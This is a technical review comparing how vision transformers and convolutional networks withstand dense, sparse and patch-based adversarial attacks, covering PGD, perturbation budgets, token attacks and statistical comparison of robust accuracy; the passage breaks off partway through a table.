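# Sparse and patch-based adversarial attacks on vision transformers, and how their robustness compares with that of convolutional networks

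## Image patches, attention, and what a sparse attack may change

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or plainly visible but confined to a small area. Early work dealt mostly with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small local filters to an image in many layers. In 2020 a second design, the vision transformer (ViT), became a serious competitor. A ViT cuts the image into a grid of squares and relates them to one another using an operation called attention.

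Several early comparisons found ViTs harder to fool than CNNs. When researchers later confined the whole change to one or a few image patches, ViTs did worse than CNNs in many of the tests. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the ranking depends on what the attacker may change, so any comparison of the two designs has to start from how each processes pixels and how researchers measure a change.

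### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² non-overlapping squares of P × P pixels, called image patches. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, P = 16 gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch then holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a vector of fixed length, which is the patch's token.

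The model then adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention alone does not take a token's position into account. It also adds a class token, which does not come from an image patch, to the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. Each layer first mixes information between tokens by attention and then processes every token separately with a small two-layer network. ViT-Base, a standard size with 86 million parameters, has 12 such layers. After the last layer, the model computes the label from the class token alone, so information from a patch can affect the label only if it reaches that token through attention.

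An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker may rewrite. Because the image grid is fixed, the position of this region affects how many tokens it changes. A 16 × 16 adversarial patch that is aligned, meaning that it covers exactly one image patch, changes only one of the 197 tokens that enter the first layer. If the attacker shifts it a few pixels down and to the right, it overlaps four image patches and changes four tokens, each only in part.

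### Attention

The attention formula predates its use on images. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set it out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The layer computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, each with its own learned matrix. It takes the dot product of a token's query with every token's key, and a larger product means a closer match. The value carries the content that a token passes on. Softmax turns one token's matching scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices.

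The d in the formula is the length of a query or key vector. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Very large scores push softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes, which hampers training. Dividing the scores by √d brings their variance back to 1. A layer in ViT-Base performs this operation 12 times in parallel. Each of these parallel operations, called heads, has its own matrices and uses vectors of length 64.

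Attention weights can become very uneven. With 197 tokens and equal scores, each token receives about 0.5% of the weight. If one key scores 5.3 points higher than all the others, its token receives half of the weight, and at 10 points higher it receives 99%. The formula sets no limit below 100% on one token's share. Because the scores depend on the image, an attacker who controls one patch's pixels has some control over how much that patch counts in the output for all the others. Only experiments can show how far attacks succeed this way.

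### Local filters

The CNN in these comparisons is usually a ResNet, from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A typical ResNet filter multiplies the values at 3 × 3 neighbouring positions by learned weights and adds up the results. The layer applies the same weights across the whole image, and each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. The next layer combines neighbouring outputs, so the region of the original image that can influence a unit, its receptive field, grows with depth.

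Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate the size of that region. The rule runs backwards through the network, and *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives it as rₗ₋₁ = sₗ·rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ), where r is the width of the region, k is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. With three stacked 3 × 3 filters of stride 1, the region grows from 1 to 3 to 5 to 7 pixels wide. Strides above 1 make it grow much faster. ResNet-50 opens with a 7 × 7 filter of stride 2 and a 3 × 3 pooling step of stride 2, and a unit after these two steps covers 11 × 11 pixels. The grid of outputs shrinks from 112 × 112 to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side. The network averages the last grid into one vector and computes the label from it.

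A CNN uses more than local information. ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, according to *receptive field*, the code library that accompanies the paper by Araujo and colleagues. Most of that region has little influence, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. In a plain stack of n layers, the nominal field grows in proportion to n, while the part with real influence grows only with √n.

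Two differences remain after this correction. The first is that a ViT can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some first-layer heads spread their attention over most of the image, while others stay local. The second difference, which seems more important for attacks, is that a CNN applies the same filter weights to every image, whereas attention computes its mixing weights from each image, including any attacked pixels.

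ViTs also need a lot of training data because they lack built-in locality. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that large ViTs performed worse than ResNets after pre-training on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and overtook them only after pre-training on much larger datasets. A ViT and a ResNet downloaded from public repositories may therefore differ in training data and recipe as well as in architecture. The DeiT family of ViTs is trained on ImageNet alone, so comparing it with ResNets also trained on ImageNet removes the difference in data. For *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) also matched the recipe, training ResNet50 and ResNet18 exactly as DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny were trained. They had found that details such as the type of normalisation layer also affect robustness.

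### The attacker and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a normal one but that the model misclassifies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines "close" by fixing in advance a set S of allowed perturbations. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ in S that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y), where x is the image, y is its true label, and L increases as the model's output moves away from y.

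A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker does not know the weights or gradients. They may be able to submit images and observe the outputs, or they may have to build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that these also fool the target. Most of the comparisons between ViTs and CNNs assume a white-box attacker, which is more useful for testing a model's weaknesses than for representing a typical attacker.

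The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It has four steps:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
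4. Project the result back: wherever the image has left the allowed set or the valid range of pixel values, replace it with the nearest permitted one. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The name says descent, although the attacker climbs the loss; climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from testing dense perturbations against CNNs on two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10, so extending the conjecture to ViTs and single patches is a guess. A better attack may still succeed where PGD fails, so any accuracy measured with PGD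 is an upper limit on the model's true robustness within the budget.

### Budgets

The allowed set S usually takes the form of a budget. Below, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Formula | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ‖δ‖∞ = largest size of any δᵢ ≤ ε | Change every pixel value, each by at most ε |
| L2 | ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε | Spread a fixed total over the image, evenly or unevenly |
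| L0 | ‖δ‖₀ = number of changed pixels ≤ s | Change up to s pixels anywhere, by any amount |
| Block-sparse | number of changed blocks ≤ K, each of p pixels | Change up to K·p pixels, grouped in K whole blocks |
| Unlimited adversarial patch | δᵢ = 0 outside a region R; xᵢ + δᵢ anywhere in [0, 1] inside it | Replace the contents of R completely |

*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) uses the block-sparse budget, which lets an attack change K blocks of pixels. This is the same as the L0 budget when each block is a single pixel, and when the blocks match a ViT's image patches, K is the number of tokens the attack can change. The paper also combines this budget with a limit of ε on the change to each pixel value, which keeps the change hard to see.

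PGD needs little modification to create an unlimited adversarial patch. The attacker overwrites the region with random noise and then updates only those pixels. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Give Me Your Attention* that even an "unlimited" patch has an L-infinity budget, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey.

These budgets limit different quantities, so a perturbation can be large under one and small under another. A dense perturbation that moves every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by one grey level, or 1/255, changes 150,528 values and has an L2 size of about 1.5. An adversarial patch that turns one mid-grey 16 × 16 square into pure black and white changes 768 values and has an L2 size of about 13.9. The patch is about nine times larger in L2 size, although it changes only about 1/200 as many values.

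Attacks that change the same number of pixels can also differ in strength. An L0 attacker with 256 pixels can put them all in one image patch, and so can do anything a one-patch attacker can. It can also change at least one pixel in each of the 196 image patches, which disturbs every token at once. In principle, the L0 attacker is therefore stronger. Joshi and colleagues consider it the less practical threat because the pixels may be scattered across the image.

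Unlike an attacker with a dense budget, one with a sparse budget must also choose where to change the image. If only one of 196 image patches can be changed, the attacker can try them all. Choosing five gives about 2.3 billion combinations, so practical attacks either score the positions with a rule that is quick to compute and take the best, or fix the positions beforehand.

### The size of one token

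A 16 × 16 patch contains 256 pixels, or 0.51% of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Some ViTs take 384 × 384 images and keep the 16-pixel grid, so they have 24 × 24 = 576 image patches, each covering 0.17% of the input. One token therefore covers about three times as large a share of the image at 224 × 224 as at 384 × 384.

Researchers have handled the difference in image size in different ways. Joshi and colleagues allowed one patch against their 224-pixel models and three against their 384-pixel ViT, which brings the share of the larger image under attack up to 0.52%. Lovisotto and colleagues used a single 16 × 16 patch for both sizes. Using three patches keeps the share of the image about the same but gives the attacker three tokens, in places it can choose, while using one patch keeps the token count the same but cuts the share by two thirds. A score for a 384-pixel model is therefore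 hard to interpret without knowing how many patches the attacker was allowed.

The grid size can also vary. ViT-B/32 uses 32 × 32 squares, so a 224-pixel image yields 49 squares, each covering 2% of the picture. A ResNet does not divide its input into a grid of squares. Its intermediate outputs pass through a 14 × 14 stage, but the receptive fields there overlap, so an adversarial patch that fits exactly into one ViT token falls within the receptive fields of many ResNet units.

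### Robust accuracy and fooling rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so higher is better. Joshi and colleagues, Lovisotto and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues report it. Gu and colleagues instead report the fooling rate, for which lower is better. They collect P images that both models being compared classify correctly, attack them, and count the Q images that a model then misclassifies. The fooling rate is Q/P.

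Robust accuracy includes images that the model misclassified before the attack, while the fooling rate excludes them, so subtracting one score from 100% does not give the other. Among the models that Lovisotto and colleagues tested, ViT-B classified 85.0% of clean images correctly and the much smaller ViT-T 73.5%. Suppose an attack fooled each model on 40% of the images it had classified correctly. Their robust accuracies would be 51.0% and 44.1%, a gap of about seven points that comes entirely from the difference in clean accuracy.

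Dividing by clean accuracy would remove the difference if each model's fooling rate were measured on all the images that model classified correctly. Gu and colleagues use only the images that both models in a pair classified correctly, and these are probably easier than average. The set also changes with the pair, so their fooling rates for DeiT-small against ResNet50 and for DeiT-tiny against ResNet18 are measured on somewhat different images.

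Sample size limits the conclusions either score can support. Joshi and colleagues tested on 300 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. The margin is about three points for the 1,000 images Lovisotto and colleagues used, and about two for the 2,500 Fu and colleagues used.

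## The argument that attention makes vision transformers more robust

In 2021 several groups attacked ViTs and CNNs with dense perturbations, which change every pixel slightly, and most of them reported that the ViTs were harder to fool. The usual explanation gives the credit to attention. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dense adversarial noise acts on fine local detail, such as edges and textures a few pixels wide. Most of it is high-frequency, meaning that it varies quickly from one pixel to the next.
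2. A CNN builds its answer from such detail. A ViT relies more on relations between distant parts of the image, which attention can compute from the first layer.
3. Dense noise should therefore fool a ViT less often than a CNN.

In 2022, Fu and colleagues called the ViT's greater robustness a common belief, then challenged it. Not all the early researchers defended every step of the argument. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) measured which architecture was more robust but did not attribute the difference to attention. Most of the evidence on frequency came from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, by Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021). The most striking experiments supporting the second premise were in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, where Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues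 (2021) removed large parts of the image.

### High-frequency noise

Shao and colleagues tested the first premise by filtering adversarial perturbations. For each model, they made an ordinary PGD perturbation and split it up with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. One filter kept only the coarsest 32 × 32 of the 224 × 224 components, and another kept only the finest 192 × 192. They turned each filtered perturbation back into pixels, added it to the image and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. The scores below are for a maximum change of ε = 0.01 per pixel value.

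| Model | Coarse part only | Fine part only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The fine part alone nearly defeats the ResNet, while the plain ViT still classifies a third of the images correctly. The last two models are hybrids. ViT-B/16-Res takes its tokens from the output of a ResNet instead of raw pixels, and T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens in several rounds before the main transformer layers. Both additions help a model learn local structure and raise accuracy on clean images, but they also bring back the sensitivity to fine noise.

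This is good evidence that the two designs are vulnerable to different frequencies. It is weaker evidence that ViTs are safer, because the whole perturbation defeats all four models. The researchers also applied the filters after running PGD, so the test shows which frequencies matter in an unrestricted perturbation. An attacker who optimised within the fine band from the start might do better against the ViT. About a quarter of the components pass through neither filter.

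Shao and colleagues also made pictures of what each model computes in its first block. Edges and lines are easy to see in the ResNets' pictures and hard to find in ViT-B/16's. To make the pictures the same size, however, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels a side and left the ResNets' at 224. An edge in the enlarged image spreads over eight times as many pixels, so the pictures don't compare the models on equal terms.

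Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) provided independent support in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 images that all their models had classified correctly, then cleaned the attacked images with JPEG compression or local smoothing, which mainly remove high frequencies. The cleaning helped plain ViTs little, as one would expect if the perturbations that fool them do not depend on high frequencies. It helped hybrids more.

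Aldahdooh and colleagues also found ViTs and hybrids more robust than CNNs under a range of attack budgets. Their plain ViTs were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a set of about 13 million images, while their CNNs were trained only on the standard 1.3 million. That difference probably doesn't explain the result. Shao and colleagues tested two CNNs with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that counts an image as robust only if all four fail. At ε = 0.001, a ResNet50 pre-trained on 940 million images had a robust accuracy of 8.1%, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet50-32x4d with no pre-training.

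### Global relations

Naseer and colleagues blacked out random image patches and measured how many images each model still classified correctly. With half of the patches removed, DeiT-S classified 70% correctly, compared with 0.1% for a ResNet50 of about the same size. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the image removed. The ViTs also remained more accurate when the researchers removed the patches covering the main object, or only those covering the background.

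Naseer and colleagues then compared each model's final features for the whole image with its features for the half-blackened version. The correlation was 0.13 for ResNet50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B. In DeiT-B, the early layers attended to all areas, while the deeper layers concentrated on the parts still visible. They concluded that ViTs are robust because their receptive field adapts to the content of the image.

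A ViT can evidently ignore a black square, but an attacker can design an adversarial patch to attract attention or to imitate another class. Naseer and colleagues also ran adversarial attacks, and the ViTs did better in all of them, but the attacks were mild. Their PGD took only five steps. Their adversarial patch was universal, meaning that one pattern had to work on every image, so the attacker could not tailor it to each one.

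Other experiments cast doubt on how much a ViT needs long-range relations. Bhojanapalli and colleagues blocked attention in trained ViTs between image patches more than a set distance apart, but let the class token attend to everything. Accuracy on clean images fell only gradually, and in most cases much less than when they blocked the same number of pairs at random. Removing all attention between image patches in the last layers also reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing it in the first layers reduced it severely. These models apparently drew much of their information from nearby patches, and the class token collected it at the end.

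Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also tested the premise in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They made each training image by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Each digit always appeared with the same kind of photograph (for example, 0 with a car and 1 with a truck), so either half was enough to identify the label. At test time, ViT-B/16 was still 99.8% accurate when they randomised the photographs, but only 48.6% accurate, about the level of guessing, when they randomised the digits. It had learned to use only the digit, which was the easier half, even though it could have related the two. The CNNs' results were nearly the same.

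One could narrow the premise to models whose attention spans the whole image, as Fu and colleagues did after their benchmark of dense attacks. Swin-T, a transformer that confines attention to local windows, scored 38.8% under PGD at ε = 0.001, far below the 53.7% of DeiT-S and close to the 35.0% of ResNet-50. The results of Shao and colleagues only partly support this narrower premise. Under AutoAttack at the same ε, their Swin-S scored 7.9%, less than the 14.3% of a small ResNet18. But T2T-ViT-14, whose main layers attend globally, also scored lower than the ResNet18, at 12.9%. Global attention is therefore not sufficient, and how a model processes pixels before the main attention layers seems to matter at least as much.

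Fu and colleagues also supported the case for global attention with an example image attacked with PGD at ε = 0.003. The attention maps of DeiT-S stayed close to those for the clean image, even in the deeper layers. But PGD at this ε reduces the accuracy of DeiT-S to 11.4%. The predicted label can evidently change even when the attention weights barely change, presumably because the attack alters the values that attention averages.

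Attention weights can also change greatly while the output stays nearly the same. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes experiments in which Jain and colleagues showed this by substituting very different attention weights in language models. A stable attention map is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is stable.

### The size of the perturbation

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) disagreed with the conclusion of the other early papers. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, they found that ViTs offer no extra security against a white-box attacker. They compared ViTs with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer models, which are ResNet variants with large-scale pre-training. For each model, they took images that it classified correctly, attacked them in six ways and counted how many it still classified correctly.

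Every model scored 0% accuracy against two of the attacks, C&W and APGD, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for a very small perturbation that changes the label, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Plain PGD also reduced every model to 0% on ImageNet.

The models differed clearly only under weaker attacks, and even then the ViTs were not the most robust. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, left the ImageNet ViTs with 23% to 30% accuracy and the ordinary ResNets with 12% and 18%, but the largest Big Transfer model kept 61%. The more hopeful findings of Mahmood and colleagues concern black-box attackers and ensembles that combine ViTs with convolutional networks, and do not support the idea that a single ViT is safe.

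Differences in budget explain most of the disagreement. Mahmood and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.062 on ImageNet, twelve to sixty times the budgets at which others had found a clear ViT lead. Shao and colleagues report results at intermediate budgets, as does *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021).

| ε | In grey levels of 1/255 | Attack | ViT | CNN | Source |
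|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | PGD, 20 steps | DeiT-S: 53.7% | ResNet-50: 35.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | PGD, 20 steps | DeiT-S: 11.4% | ResNet-50: 1.4% | Fu and colleagues |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | PGD, 20 steps | DeiT-S: 2.9% | ResNet-50: 0.2% | Fu and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | PGD, 40 steps | ViT-B/16: 0.9% | ResNet50-32x4d: 0.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| 0.016 | 4 | AutoAttack | DeiT-S: 0.0% | ResNet-50: 0.0% | Bai and colleagues |
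| 0.062 | 16 | APGD | ViT-B/16: 0.0% | ResNet-50: 0.0% | Mahmood and colleagues |

In the first three rows, DeiT-S's lead shrinks from 18.7 percentage points to 10.0 and then to 2.7. The ratio between the two models' accuracies grows, however, and at ε = 0.005 DeiT-S still classifies about sixteen times as many images correctly as ResNet-50. Even so, the attack at that strength succeeds about 97% of the time against DeiT-S and almost always against ResNet-50.

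The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of model. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-S more accurate than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, as under PGD, with 51.9% against 25.4% at ε = 0.001 and 7.7% against 1.2% at ε = 0.003. Their version of the C&W attack was far weaker. At ε = 0.003, DeiT-S kept 44.2% accuracy under C&W and 11.4% under PGD. Its lead over ResNet-50 was 31 points under C&W and 10 under PGD, so a weak attack can make the advantage look three times as large.

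The smallest budgets, ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.003, are also smaller than any change an ordinary image file can hold. Such a file stores whole grey levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the file is already the size that the model takes as input, an attacker can stay within these budgets only by writing fractional values directly into the model's input. The ViT's lead was widest under these attacks, which nobody could carry out by submitting an ordinary file of that size. The scores measure how quickly a model's loss rises close to an image, which is of scientific interest, but they have little bearing on the safety of a deployed classifier.

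Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a perturbation budget of exactly one grey level, the smallest to which this objection does not apply. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images and used an eight-step PGD attack. Among models trained only on standard ImageNet, the ViTs were clearly more robust than ResNets of equal size. Among models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets did better against FGSM and the ViTs did better against PGD. The researchers suspected that FGSM benefits from the ViT's first layer, a single large linear map over each image patch, which lets one gradient step produce a pattern coordinated across the whole patch. In their list of takeaways, they called the two designs "equally vulnerable" to PGD, which is more cautious than both their description of the results and later authors' use of the paper.

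### Matched training

Many of these comparisons used published models that had been trained differently. Published ViTs are usually trained with heavy augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Shao and colleagues defended comparing models trained differently, arguing that any single training recipe might suit one design better than the other. Bai and colleagues disagreed and tried to isolate the effect of the architecture.

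They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have about 22 and 25 million parameters, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 reduced it to 22.1% and 17.8%, a gap of about four points. Fu and colleagues had found a gap of 26 points using the same attack and ε on the official versions of these models.

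The official recipe trains DeiT for 300 epochs with several extra forms of augmentation and regularisation that Bai and colleagues left out. That probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because the two groups' ResNet-50 scores also differ, by almost eight points. Shao and colleagues found a training effect of similar size. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation scored 59.8%, against 39.8% for the usual ViT-B/16. This optimiser looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The 20-point gap is almost as large as the one between ViT-B/16 and the ResNets they tested.

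Ordinary training leaves both designs at 0% accuracy when the budget reaches 4/255, so Bai and colleagues compared them at that standard size using adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack has already altered. Against PGD with 100 steps, ResNet-50 then reached 32.3% and DeiT-S 40.3%. The researchers next replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, which ViTs use. ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU the ResNet also reached 40.3%, and under AutoAttack the two models were level at 35.5%.

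The training recipes still differed in two ways, because DeiT's optimiser, AdamW, made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and DeiT's strong augmentation made it unstable. Attention also gave no measurable advantage when DeiT-S was trained with the CNN's optimiser and no strong augmentation. Its robust accuracy fell to 31.9%, almost the same as the ReLU version of ResNet-50, although its clean accuracy also dropped, to 59.9%.

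*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarizes this study as overturning claims that rested on mismatched set-ups. It attributes the ResNet's improvement against PGD and AutoAttack to AdamW and strong augmentation, but in the study's experiments those two changes failed, and switching to GELU closed the gap.

Augmentation did matter in a test with adversarial patches. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with pieces from a dictionary of textures and optimises their pattern. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy against four pieces and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Training the ResNet with CutMix too raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAug, a set of random image distortions, raised it to 52.4%. With ten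 pieces, the ResNet was ahead by 5.6 points.

This result also weakens the argument that attention explains why vision transformers tolerate missing image patches. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet50 as trained without augmentation, whereas the DeiT models were trained with it. Some of the very large gap they found may therefore come from training on damaged images. How much is unclear, because an optimised texture disturbs an image differently from a black square.

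Bai and colleagues still credited attention with better performance on images that differ from the training data without any attacker's involvement, such as blurred photographs or pictures in an unusual style. DeiT-S kept its lead on these images whichever training recipe was used. Two of the researchers soon revised that view with other colleagues in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They trained every model with the standard DeiT recipe and gave a ResNet three features of newer designs: a first layer that cuts the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. This attention-free network beat DeiT-S on all four of their benchmarks. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, it scored 33.0% against 29.1%. Cutting the image into 16-pixel patches alone raised one model's score on stylised images from 10.6% to 17.0%,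 slightly above DeiT-S. These tests involved no adversarial attack, but they show how easily attention can be credited with gains that come from other design features introduced alongside it.

Pinto and colleagues objected to matched training altogether. They argued that cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs makes it underperform, so the comparison is of little use to someone who wants the best available model. They kept each design's own training recipe and compared ViT and Swin with Big Transfer models and ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers. They found "no clear winner" on natural shifts in the data or on the reliability of the models' confidence scores. Their objection is reasonable for choosing a model to deploy, but it doesn't support the claim about attention, which is causal and has to be tested with the other differences held fixed.

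Researchers writing in 2026 no longer start by assuming that attention makes models more robust. Mondal and Jagtap describe transformers in general as potentially very brittle under small perturbations. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) assume that ViTs are vulnerable much as CNNs are, and analyse a simplified two-layer ViT mathematically. In their model, one image patch contains a signal vector μ that determines the label, and the others contain only random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can perturb each patch by up to a distance τ.

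If τ is small compared with the length of μ, adversarial training teaches the model to attend to the patch with the signal. At moderate τ, still below the length of μ, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise that attention would have to learn. The attention weights then stay almost uniform, and the ViT reduces to a linear model. Given enough data, the same bound on the error under attack holds in both cases. With C as a constant, it simplifies to

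error under attack ≤ exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²)

The bound depends on how much of the signal the attacker leaves intact, relative to the noise. When attention works, the model learns faster and from sparser signals, but the guarantee does not improve. The theory covers an attacker who changes every patch by a limited amount, so it does not settle what happens when the attacker can rewrite one patch completely but cannot change the others.

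## Token attacks, whose budget is counted in image patches

Joshi and colleagues studied an attacker who can completely rewrite a few image patches but cannot change the others. They counted the budget in tokens and argued that attacks should be designed around the architecture they target. Their main finding in 2021 was that ResNets outperformed transformers by up to about 30 percentage points when the attacker could change a single token. That gap depends on one ResNet, and when the same group repeated the test on far more images in 2023, a ViT outperformed that ResNet.

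### How the attack works

The attacker knows the model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping square blocks. Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels coincide with the ViT's image patches.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L at every pixel of the clean image, and give each block b the score S(b) = √(Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|²), where the sum runs over the pixels i in the block.
3. Select the K blocks with the highest scores.
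4. Add a multiple of the gradient to the pixels in those blocks, which raises the loss, and leave every other pixel as it was.
5. In the "mixed-norm" version only, clip each changed pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value.
6. Compute a fresh gradient and return to step 4, until the label changes or 100 rounds have passed.

If the attacker moves a block by a small L2 distance r, the loss rises by at most about r · S(b), so the score S(b) is a good measure of how much small changes can raise the loss. But the attack picks its blocks only once and may then change them a lot, so changing a block with a lower score could have raised the loss more. Fu and colleagues later used attention to choose the patch instead.

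When each block is one pixel, the sum in step 2 has a single term and the score becomes |∂L/∂xᵢ|. Step 3 then picks the K most sensitive pixels anywhere in the image, which is an ordinary sparse attack. The idea comes from JSMA, which scores single pixels using the gradients of the separate class outputs. Joshi and colleagues simplified the score and extended it to blocks.

Step 4 uses the gradient itself, whereas PGD uses only its sign. Pixels therefore change slowly in a model with small gradients, so the step size has to suit the model. The researchers tuned the settings for each model and chose a step size of 0.2 for ResNet-101 and 0.1 for the others. Their example images look almost untouched, even with 20 patches changed and no limit on the size of the changes, and they had to brighten the perturbations tenfold to show them. The attack stops once the label changes, so it may change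 pixels much less than its budget allows.

### Results for whole patches and scattered pixels

The researchers downloaded trained models from PyTorch Image Models (timm), a public library, and attacked them on a fixed random set of 300 ImageNet images. The reported percentages are multiples of 1/301, so they probably used 301 images. Besides ViTs and ResNets, they tested a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer, and MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes the tokens with fixed learned weights instead of attention. One of the two DeiT models was trained by distillation, which means it also learned to match the outputs of a teacher network.

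The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The attacker could change the selected pixels without limit.

| Model | No attack | 256 scattered pixels | 1 patch | 2 patches | 5 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 88.7 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ViT-384 (three times as many patches) | 90.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT | 85.7 | 4.7 | 17.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Distilled DeiT | 87.7 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
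| MLP-Mixer | 83.7 | 6.0 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7 | 23.6 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 8.6 |

Changing a single patch, 0.5% of the image, makes most of these models misclassify most images. The paper describes ViT-384 as the most vulnerable, but its attacker could change three patches, while the others could change only one. ViT-224 does no better against two patches than ViT-384 does against three, so the table is no evidence that a larger input makes a ViT weaker.

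All three ResNets score higher than the 224-pixel transformers in the one-patch column. Whether that means anything depends on the sampling error, which Joshi and colleagues did not report. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. He wrote them for tests of language models, but they apply to any test scored as right or wrong. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

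SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 20% and n = 300, this is 2.3 percentage points. Dividing the difference between two models by its standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), gives a z-score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a z-score above 1 as very weak evidence, gives 1.96 as the conventional threshold and treats anything above 5 as beyond doubt. The comparisons for the one-patch attack, with n = 301, are as follows.

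| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 over distilled DeiT | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
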